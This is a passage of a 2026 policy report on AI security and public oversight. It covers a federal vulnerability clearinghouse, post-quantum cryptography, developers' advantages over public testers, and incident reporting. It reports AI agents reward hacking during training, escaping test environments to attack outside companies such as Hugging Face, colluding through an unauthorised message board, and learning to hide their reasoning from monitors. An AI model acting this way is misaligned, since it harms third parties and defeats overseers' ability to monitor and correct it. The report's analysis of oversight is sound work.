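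At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and prioritising flaws. It gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, and declined to name the companies taking part. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable but doubted that this one had enough analysts. She warned that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also pointed out that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers. He thought the government would be more useful in telling organisations about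 a flaw and what to do about it.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, went further and argued that companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had each started a coordination project. Lorenc's and Stamos's employers both sell software security, so they have some reason to prefer a private solution. Stamos's other objection, which does not depend on that interest, was that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, but the administration had cut the agency's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure companies. The Treasury was an odd replacement for CISA. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but Moussouris noted that researchers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and already had working relationships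 with CISA.

Senator Mark Warner objected in June to making participation voluntary, which he thought would put banks and national security at risk. Mandatory participation would bring in companies that prefer to stay out, but it would also lengthen the analysts' queue. Voluntary participation also has a legal weakness. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.

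### Hospitals, banks and utilities

CISA's directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so its three-day deadline does not apply to a town's water company. The White House told CISA to help such organisations, rather than ordering them to act, by making cybersecurity tools and services easier to obtain. It named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should benefit. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

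The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for these tools or for the clearinghouse. It noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for Gold Eagle in its 2027 budget. Kertai and Castro had suggested $500 million in matching credits for organisations that use frontier models to find and reduce flaws in critical systems.

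A small hospital that uses a model to find security flaws still needs someone to decide which ones matter, install the fixes and make sure that medical equipment keeps working. Some industrial systems are custom-built and cannot take a standard fix, so their operators need advice on reducing the risk in other ways. Gold Eagle could provide that advice, which would help many utilities more than a longer list of flaws.

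### A weakness in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about AI developers' discoveries in cryptography. The developers found the weakness but could not repair it alone. A company can fix its own products, but only the governments and businesses that own other systems, such as military radios or a tax office's servers, can replace the encryption in them.

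The NSA published separate advice the same day for systems that handle classified information, intelligence and military operations. The agency called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In their joint statement, the three agencies sounded calmer and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

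Both descriptions can be right because some secrets have to last for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If an agency needs four years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for 25 years after it sends them, the last message under the old encryption is safe only if nobody can break that encryption for 29 years. That agency has good reason to hurry even if no attack works today.

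The agencies recommended post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a powerful enough quantum computer could break widely used methods such as RSA. The recommendation suggests that the AI discoveries also affect these older methods, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the agencies did not name the systems involved.

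The government had started this work before the December statement. On 23 June, the White House issued an order on cryptography that put OMB and the National Cyber Director in charge of the federal transition, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan. The objective was to remove as much of the risk "as feasible" by 31 December 2030, which leaves agencies some room to miss the date.

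The NSA's existing timetable for national security systems was stricter. New purchases had to meet its post-quantum standard from 2027, and owners had until 2030 to retire older systems that did not meet it, according to InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026). The December advice to owners was to start work at once.

Governments first have to find out where they use cryptography, which can be hard because so many products contain it, and then decide what to replace first. The NSA gave priority to firmware, the basic software built into a device, and to the hardware that checks whether the firmware is genuine. This check relies on a digital signature, and an attacker who could forge one could install malicious firmware that the device would trust. Owners may be unable to change the signature method after buying a device, so equipment bought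 in 2026 with an unsuitable method could need replacing a few years later. The NSA told owners to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the government's advice. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aimed to finish most critical systems by the end of March that year, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Cloudflare's chief executive said "new information" had prompted the change. The new deadline is stronger evidence that the discoveries were serious than a signature on a joint statement, because it requires Cloudflare to do the work sooner.

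Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that about 70% of internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. He still wanted organisations to act immediately to meet the British and American goal of upgrading by the start of 2031. The share of traffic protected tends to overstate progress, because a few large companies can protect much of the traffic by updating their own software. It is a poor guide to whether old equipment in hospitals, power stations and government offices has been upgraded.

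The new methods may need replacing too. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US government's post-quantum standards. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today. They still advised organisations to move to the new standards and to make sure they could change methods again quickly. The NSA therefore told system owners to buy equipment with spare memory and processing power, so that they could switch methods later without replacing it.

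## Why developers hold most of the practice

Developers lead in safeguarding models, containing agents and testing models throughout training. Several advantages could explain this. Developers hold the models and the records of how customers use them, pay more for skilled people, and have more money and computing power. They can also change how they work without asking permission. Some of these advantages explain the lead better than others, and governments could reduce some of them by spending more.

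### Holding the models

A developer's staff usually know a new model long before outsiders do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before release, and companies may never release some of their most important systems.

The staff can also change how a model learns. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. An outside tester with only the finished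 model could have reported these behaviors but could not have removed them this way.

Anthropic later trained another model on 80 exercises that it knew rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The evidence is the company's own and comes from simulated attacks. But an agency could not have run the experiment without Anthropic's private training exercises. Developers' records of customers' requests add to their advantage over agencies.

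Outsiders can still find serious weaknesses in models they don't control. Xander Davies's team at UK AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies said companies then try to fix the problems and report back, so the developer's control over the model matters most at the repair stage. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two bodies with having "materially improved the security of our systems".

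A developer may also fail to examine the records and models it holds. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Its reviewers also dismissed some accurate warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, warns that some internal models may never be evaluated, such as versions that a small research team uses with the safeguards removed.

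### People and pay

Developers can offer much higher salaries than public bodies. The table compares a security engineering job at Anthropic with three public ones. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised for a research scientist at CAISI, and the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertised for people to attack models' safeguards. The third public job was at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, in a unit that is part of a government programme on AI security.

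| Employer | Work | Date | Published salary | In dollars, at $1.33 to the pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security engineering | January 2026 | $300,000–$405,000, plus equity | – |
| CAISI | Evaluating AI systems | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | – |
| UK AISI | Attacking safeguards | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Offensive security research | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$68,000 |

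The lowest salary for the Anthropic job was about 50% higher than the top of CAISI's range. The jobs are not identical, so the table gives only a rough idea of what one person would gain by moving.

Comparing salaries also leaves out company shares, which can be worth far more. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025. About 600 people sold shares worth $6.6 billion in total, an average of $11 million each. Someone on CAISI's top salary would need 56 years to earn that average. A new recruit could not count on a similar gain, but governments could not plausibly raise salaries enough to match it.

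The British government has partly addressed the problem of low public-sector pay. UK AISI pays its most senior researchers a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. These posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The Alan Turing Institute's pay range is much lower, which suggests that UK AISI's pay is an exception even within publicly backed AI security research.

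UK AISI has also attracted people who could earn more elsewhere. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. According to the institute, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Davies chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute can offer staff early access to several companies' models, which no single developer can, and it advertises freedom from product pressure.

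American officials agree that pay is a problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the people CAISI needed could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST recruited for one CAISI post under a special power it can use when there is a "severe shortage of candidates".

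Pay explains only some of CAISSI's difficulties. It accepts only US citizens, whereas UK AISI may consider applicants of any nationality. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was willing to run the centre, but the White House removed him within days. *Who is Arvind Raman?* in the Financial Express reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's resignation.

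ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) mentions other departures from the centre, but not how many people left or where they went. The evidence therefore shows experienced people moving from developers into both governments, but not how many have moved the other way. Some of the American losses clearly had political causes that higher salaries would not have removed.

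### Money and computing power

Computing power explains less of developers' lead in testing than one might expect, because running a trained model can be cheap. At the median cost that UK AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, twelve attempts at the institute's hardest simulated network would cost about $2,000. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing resources.

Computing power matters far more for training. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. A developer can train several versions of a model and compare how safely they behave, while an agency could not afford to repeat even one full run. This helps explain why developers know more about preventing bad behaviour during training, even where public testers are equally good at detecting it afterwards.

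Money also lets a company reassign many people at once. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic first described the effort publicly in this detail on 31 August.

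According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which suggests that CAISSI has a few dozen people. The engineers Anthropic moved therefore probably outnumbered its entire staff. At $300,000 a year each, the bottom of Anthropic's pay range for security engineers, three months of their work would cost $11.25 million, more than CAISSI's $10 million appropriation for a whole year.

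The comparison measures resources more than skill. Anthropic's engineers were repairing their own company's systems, and most had been building products, while CAISSI's staff specialise in testing other companies' models. But the difference in scale matters because the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISSI seventeen assignments, including voluntary standards, national security evaluations and analysis of foreign competitors. Its appropriation, divided equally, would provide less than $600,000 for each.

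CAISSI's appropriation has not changed for three fiscal years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the failure of such amendments to a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. Either way, CAISSI could not expand as its work grew, whereas Anthropic's managers could move staff as soon as they saw a need.

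### Freedom to change practice

Anthropic did not need a new law, budget vote or public consultation to change its priorities. In April, it also froze all changes to its training exercises for about a month. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the exercises and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Anthropic made further changes after its models broke into outside systems. It briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and built a filter that detects an agent trying to escape, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices. By 31 August, a month after disclosing the incidents, it had resumed both its own cyber evaluations and those run by outsiders. These changes took weeks, though a company may make smaller ones in days.

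A public body can work at a similar pace to developers when it controls the affected system. After the incident in its own testing, UK AISI took about two months to tighten its controls and resume most of its tests. Governments are slower when a change requires a new budget or action by many separate agencies. Developers are therefore faster largely because one organisation makes the decision, employs the staff and controls the affected system.

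That freedom can also create security problems. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning and make later monitoring less useful. A slower organisation might have had fewer faults to repair, but it would also have learned less.

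### Britain and the United States

A large AI industry does not automatically produce a strong public testing body. Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States but gives its testing body several times as much money and staff, even though American officials can recruit from the leading companies and CAISI has an office in San Francisco.

The two governments have treated their testers differently. Britain made exceptions to its pay rules, opened posts to foreign applicants and gave UK AISI close links to the prime minister's office. Transformer also reports that UK AISI contributes to regulation and works with other government agencies. Its staff can therefore expect ministers and regulators to use their findings.

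CAISI has had less stable management, and its acting director also runs NIST. According to CNA, a senior Commerce Department official said the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director to help manage the centre around April. Several senior officials could therefore claim authority over a small organisation whose duties Congress had not written into law. Some lawmakers also worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

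Britain may have had a stronger reason than the United States to invest. It cannot control most frontier developers, so it has to give them a reason to cooperate, and skilled testers are useful to them. The US government can influence the same companies through export controls, contracts and direct pressure. This explanation fits the facts, but two countries are too few to prove it, and CAISI is only one part of American testing.

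The comparison helps separate two possible causes of the developers' lead, their resources and their control of the models. Britain bought skilled people and computing power, and with them UK AISI matched developers at finding weaknesses in safeguards. But Britain could not buy control of the models, so the institute's budget and expertise did not guarantee access when Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it in September 2026. More public spending would therefore do more to close the gap in skills than the gap in access.

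### Why a leading company may still do too little

A developer may know more about security than any government and still spend too little on it, because the developer pays for the protection while other people may suffer much of the harm if someone steals a model. Hospitals and their patients, for example, would suffer most of the damage if criminals used a stolen model to attack hospital computers.

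An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the theft of a model would cause $5 billion of harm, including $400 million in lost sales for the company. The company has a 5% chance of such a theft each year. One security measure would reduce the chance to 2% and cost $50 million a year. A second would reduce it to 1% for another $30 million.

A measure's value to the company is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the company's own loss. For the first measure, that is 3% of $400 million, or $12 million. Its value to society is 3% of the total loss of $5 billion, or $150 million. A company that considered only lost sales would refuse to pay $50 million for the measure, although it is worth three times that much to society.

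The usual reply is that a theft would cost the company much more than lost sales, because customers might leave, victims might sue, and a rival might learn research secrets. If these add $1.5 billion to the company's share of the harm, that share rises to $1.9 billion, while the total is still $5 billion.

| Invented example | Annual cost | Value to company if it loses $400 million | Value to company if it loses $1.9 billion | Value to everyone |
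|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measure (5% to 2%) | $50 million | $12 million | $57 million | $150 million |
| Second measure (2% to 1%) | $30 million | $4 million | $19 million | $50 million |

The company would now buy the first measure but not the second, even though the second is also worth more to society than it costs. Reputation, liability and the value of secrets therefore reduce underinvestment but may not end it. The remaining underinvestment depends on the company's share of the harm, which nobody can estimate reliably for a real theft.

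The company's share also depends on who the thief is. A rival that stole research secrets could take customers, so the company has a strong commercial reason to stop it. A foreign intelligence service might use a stolen model secretly and never compete for customers. The company might then lose little money, although the public harm could be enormous. Its commercial incentive is therefore likely to be weakest against foreign intelligence services, which are the hardest attackers to stop.

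AI Frontiers adds that strict security can slow research and put off potential recruits, so a company with weaker protection might overtake a careful one. Companies also benefit from security work that others pay for, which gives each a reason to wait for someone else to do it. For example, if one developer fixes a flaw in a free software library that the whole industry uses, its competitors become safer too. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked partnerships for joint investment sixth among the most important priorities.

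Developers do invest in security without being legally required to, as Anthropic's effort in April shows. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also notes that the company allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, a measure RAND expects at SL4. The commentary estimates, without explaining how, that frontier developers are at roughly SL3 overall, a little above Thiergart's 2025 estimate. It argues that many staff care about catastrophic risks and that some developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors can consider the public interest as well as profit. This legal form permits more spending on security but does not require it, and shareholder pressure could grow if the companies go public.

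Anthropic attributes the April effort to its models' growing capability and its own heavier use of agents. Embarrassment may also have played a part, because in March the company had accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products and information about Mythos Preview.

AI Frontiers argues that companies often react to breaches too late because good security takes a long time to build. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its security effort strengthened many of its own systems but overlooked evaluations run by outside contractors, in which its models had been reaching real companies since April. Those companies suffered the immediate harm, and Anthropic discovered the problem only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate.

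### What companies cannot easily get

Intelligence agencies can learn about an attack before it reaches a developer's network because they intercept communications, recruit informants and see attacks on many targets. A developer can study attempted attacks on its own systems and buy reports from security companies, but it cannot lawfully spy on a foreign agency.

Governments can also punish attackers. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first among their priorities. A company can make an attack harder, but only a state can respond with sanctions, criminal charges or military force. These threats deter attackers only if the government can identify them and is willing to act, so they do not replace a developer's own defences.

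The same legal authority can be used against developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the US government made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. Anthropic knew more about the models than any official, but it could not overrule the decision.

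Governments also have an advantage in vetting that companies cannot easily buy, because private employers cannot search intelligence files. UK AISI's recruits must pass a criminal record check and a basic government security check, and the institute strongly prefers candidates eligible for a stricter check against links to terrorism. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could require security clearances for key staff at companies whose models affect national security. Those companies would then depend on the state to approve these employees.

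## How knowledge passes between developers and governments

Intelligence agencies and developers each have information the other cannot get on its own, the agencies about attackers and the developers about their own models. They exchange some of it when staff change employers, and the rest through testing agreements, warnings about attackers, incident reports, technical standards, private evaluators and legal demands for information.

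### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how they do it and what traces they leave. An agency that watches a foreign hacking group can warn a developer which software flaw the group is using, and the developer can tell the agency how the group uses the developer's models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants governments and developers to share more of this information with each other. It cites Microsoft's work with OpenAI on monitoring attackers as an example of what companies already know.

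Secrecy rules often stop governments from sharing what they know with developers, because a warning can reveal how the agency learned of the threat. Suppose an agency told a company that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit one of its engineers. If the company suddenly moved the engineer to other work, the foreign service might guess that someone had read its messages. CSET suggests that agencies can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. This would help a developer build better defences, but the developer still wouldn't know which attack to expect.

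Agencies can give classified warnings to people with security clearances, but few companies are set up to receive them. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company without proper vetting cannot receive classified threat intelligence. They describe two remedies. The government could extend its normal clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run only some of the checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Partial checks would be quicker but might not entitle anyone to read classified reports. Even a fully cleared security chief may be unable to tell uncleared engineers why they need to change something.

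A government can use secret knowledge to test a company's models without sharing that knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET. The agency's experts can recognise a dangerous answer without telling the company what the correct one would be. The company learns that it has a problem, but may not learn enough to build its own version of the test.

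A developer can also warn public bodies by letting them use a new model, so that they see what attackers may soon be able to do. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. The White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's proposal to give more organisations access to the model. A 2026 letter published by Rep. Latta's office mentions this dispute and asks for consistent criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access. Without such criteria, a hospital or bank cannot know whether it will get a model in time to prepare.

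### What the experts ranked highest

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Researchers from Irregular and RAND had invited 30 people to preliminary interviews and spoken to five, including one American and one British official. These interviews helped them list 60 possible projects.

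At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added more ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

The researchers converted the importance scores from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. They calculated cost-effectiveness from the averages:

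cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, so a project that joins three others gets a quarter of the credit. This is why a public collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness (2.29) with an importance score of only 8.75. Protocols for sharing incidents scored 32.5 for importance but only 0.59 for cost-effectiveness, because the experts thought they would take more effort, the researchers found more people already working on them, or both.

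The table shows where the main proposals for cooperation and oversight ranked. A dash means a proposal was outside the published top ten. The last column gives the company whose business the proposal could help, according to the study's disclosure statement.

| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Company that could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 1 | – | None named |
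| Information and incident sharing | 2 | 6 | None named |
| Permission rules for agents | 3 | – | Watertight AI |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | – | Irregular |
| Auditing protocols | 7 | – | Irregular |
| Risk management for agents | 10 | 4 | Watertight AI |
| Collection of security resources | – | 1 | None named |
| Specifications for red teaming | – | 2 | Irregular |
| Incident response playbooks | – | 3 | None named |
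| Security standards | – | 7 | Irregular |
| Government-supported background checks | – | 10 | None named |

The exact order means little because one participant's score could change it. If all 14 participants scored a project and one of them changed a 5 to a 4, its average would fall by 90/14, or about 6 points. Auditing protocols, in seventh place, scored less than 4 points above risk management for agents, in tenth. The second-placed item combines incident reporting with wider information sharing. Incident reporting alone would have ranked just outside the top ten, so the item's high rank must come mainly from information sharing.

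The commercial interests are more direct than the usual industry funding. Two of the paper's authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. But the disclosure does not list information sharing among the proposals that would help either company, so the high rank of information sharing is less suspect than the ranks of red teaming and auditing. The published top ten also omits auditing protocols, which goes against Irregular's interests, even though the appendix gives them the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74.

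### Why competitors hold back

Gekker and colleagues think people already understand the need to share information, but lack institutions that make it safe and quick. A developer that describes an attack on its systems may reveal how those systems work, and a rival could use the admission to win over worried customers. The developer's lawyers may fear that the report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Competition law is another worry, because regulators may be suspicious when an industry's leading companies meet in private. Lawyers had a further reason for caution because American legal protections for sharing threat information were due to expire in September 2026.

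Sharing security findings quickly matters more in AI than in most industries, because developers replace their models so often. A flaw that one company finds today may be irrelevant within months. If the company spends those months negotiating what it may disclose, the others get the warning too late. Few people know enough about both machine learning and cybersecurity to analyse reports of flaws, so early delays could create a long backlog.

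The main proposal is an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that serve finance, energy and health care. Members would report attacks and near-misses to a trusted staff, who would remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. Agencies could deal with one organisation instead of each company separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already does some coordination, but Gekker and colleagues find that it covers only some leading companies and lacks depth on security.

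Like Gold Eagle, such a centre would need strong protection against hackers. It would also have to discourage members from reading others' reports without contributing their own. Gekker and colleagues suggest making some benefits depend on reporting. That might produce more reports, though a company could still submit only its least embarrassing ones.

### Incident reports

The Hugging Face breach shows why a government needs reports from developers as well as victims. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that the company had told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could describe the damage but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI, which held the records that explained the attack, identified its own models as the cause five days later.

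In the EU, providers of the most capable models must by law report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, admitted in November that the reports received had not given her staff an overall picture. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies cannot report incidents they have not detected, and detecting them requires better monitoring.

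Late reports are also hard to spot from outside. OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message one another (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took to file it.

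The reporting duty may not apply to the kind of incident that caused the most alarm in 2026. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July breach probably falls outside the rules, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. But in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies have reported such incidents anyway, but if Küsters is right, they could legally stop.

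American developers can report control incidents to the government under the voluntary practices of October 2026. CSET expects companies to hesitate to report because doing so could harm their reputations. It proposes a government body that would receive sensitive reports and pass them to the agencies that need them. It also wants a secure line for employees, who may know about incidents that their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

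### Technical standards

A standard turns one organisation's experience into instructions that others can follow. Developers contribute their knowledge of running large models, and governments contribute methods they have used to protect secrets. The SL5 Task Force combined the two when it adapted government rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. When agencies and developers work together on a standard, agencies learn which measures developers consider practical, and developers learn what officials may later require.

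Writing standards can also help governments learn where regulation would fail. CSET notes that an attempt to write best practices may show that a requirement, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, is infeasible. Discovering this during drafting causes far fewer problems than discovering it after a law has passed.

The people who know enough to write an AI security standard often work for the companies it will apply to, and they may favour measures their employers already use. Standards also describe what an organisation should do, so an official can't learn from one whether a particular developer does it.

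According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the EU's AI Office expects providers to sign its code of practice for general-purpose models or to meet the aims of its three chapters in another way. A provider that refuses to sign must therefore explain what it does instead, so officials learn something about its practices either way.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators have inside access to several companies, so they can learn things that no single developer knows. METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI agents can do and how they behave. Irregular works for both developers and governments. If its contracts allow it, an evaluator that learns how one company's agents conceal their actions can look for the same behaviour in other companies' agents and build better tests for a public agency.

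METR was one of two organisations that examined the July breach at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored. This outside finding gives other developers a reason to check closely what their own tests reward.

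But OpenAI had limited the review to one week in July, so it did not cover the earlier warning signs. A company that invites an evaluator in can decide which records the evaluator sees, what the evaluator may publish and whether the evaluator comes back.

Money creates a similar problem, because a firm that depends on developers' fees may avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. Irregular is in a particularly awkward position because it was involved in a security failure that an independent evaluator might need to investigate. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests to a faulty configuration at Irregular.

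Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it in a 12 September 2026 essay that called for developers to control the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and notice a problem that a short test before release would miss. The evaluator could also see whether staff acted on warnings, which OpenAI failed to do before July.

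A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, or it could keep the evaluator in the building but away from the most sensitive projects. A stronger arrangement would let the evaluator choose what to inspect, report serious dangers directly to a government and stay for a fixed term unless an independent body agreed to remove it. The company would lose some control over its secrets, so it would have reason to insist on careful vetting and limits on publication.

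Researchers who test a public model without an invitation have even less protection, because the developer may suspend their accounts or sue them for trying to misuse it. CSET proposes legal protection for such work, but it is hard to decide before the tests begin who counts as a genuine researcher.

European law gives evaluators more leverage. Virkkunen said the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test the models. A developer can still replace an evaluator it dislikes, but it must find another. The Commission can then ask who did the testing and judge whether the tester was competent and independent.

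### The Commission's demands for information

Europe's experience in 2026 shows how much difference legal power makes. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March, before the office could enforce the rules, one of its officials complained that larger providers were reluctant to share information, although some smaller ones had been helpful. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. That date comes from Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is less plausible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

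In one set of questions, about security, the Commission asked how providers protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they used outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. It did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen said they included some of the most advanced developers. A separate set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

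The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, but Mondaq explains that a provider of general-purpose models can be fined for not answering, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Providers do not face this risk for a misleading blog post. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the main rules.

The Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bloomberg, and again on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. In early December, Bloomberg's sources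 expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure test environments, but it has few specialists. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

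The AI Office has other ways to catch a misleading answer. Mätzler reports that it has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. These businesses may notice faults that the provider has not mentioned. Whistleblowers can say whether staff follow a written security policy, which the office cannot tell from reading the policy.

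### American state laws and the White House accord

In the United States, the first legal duties came from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

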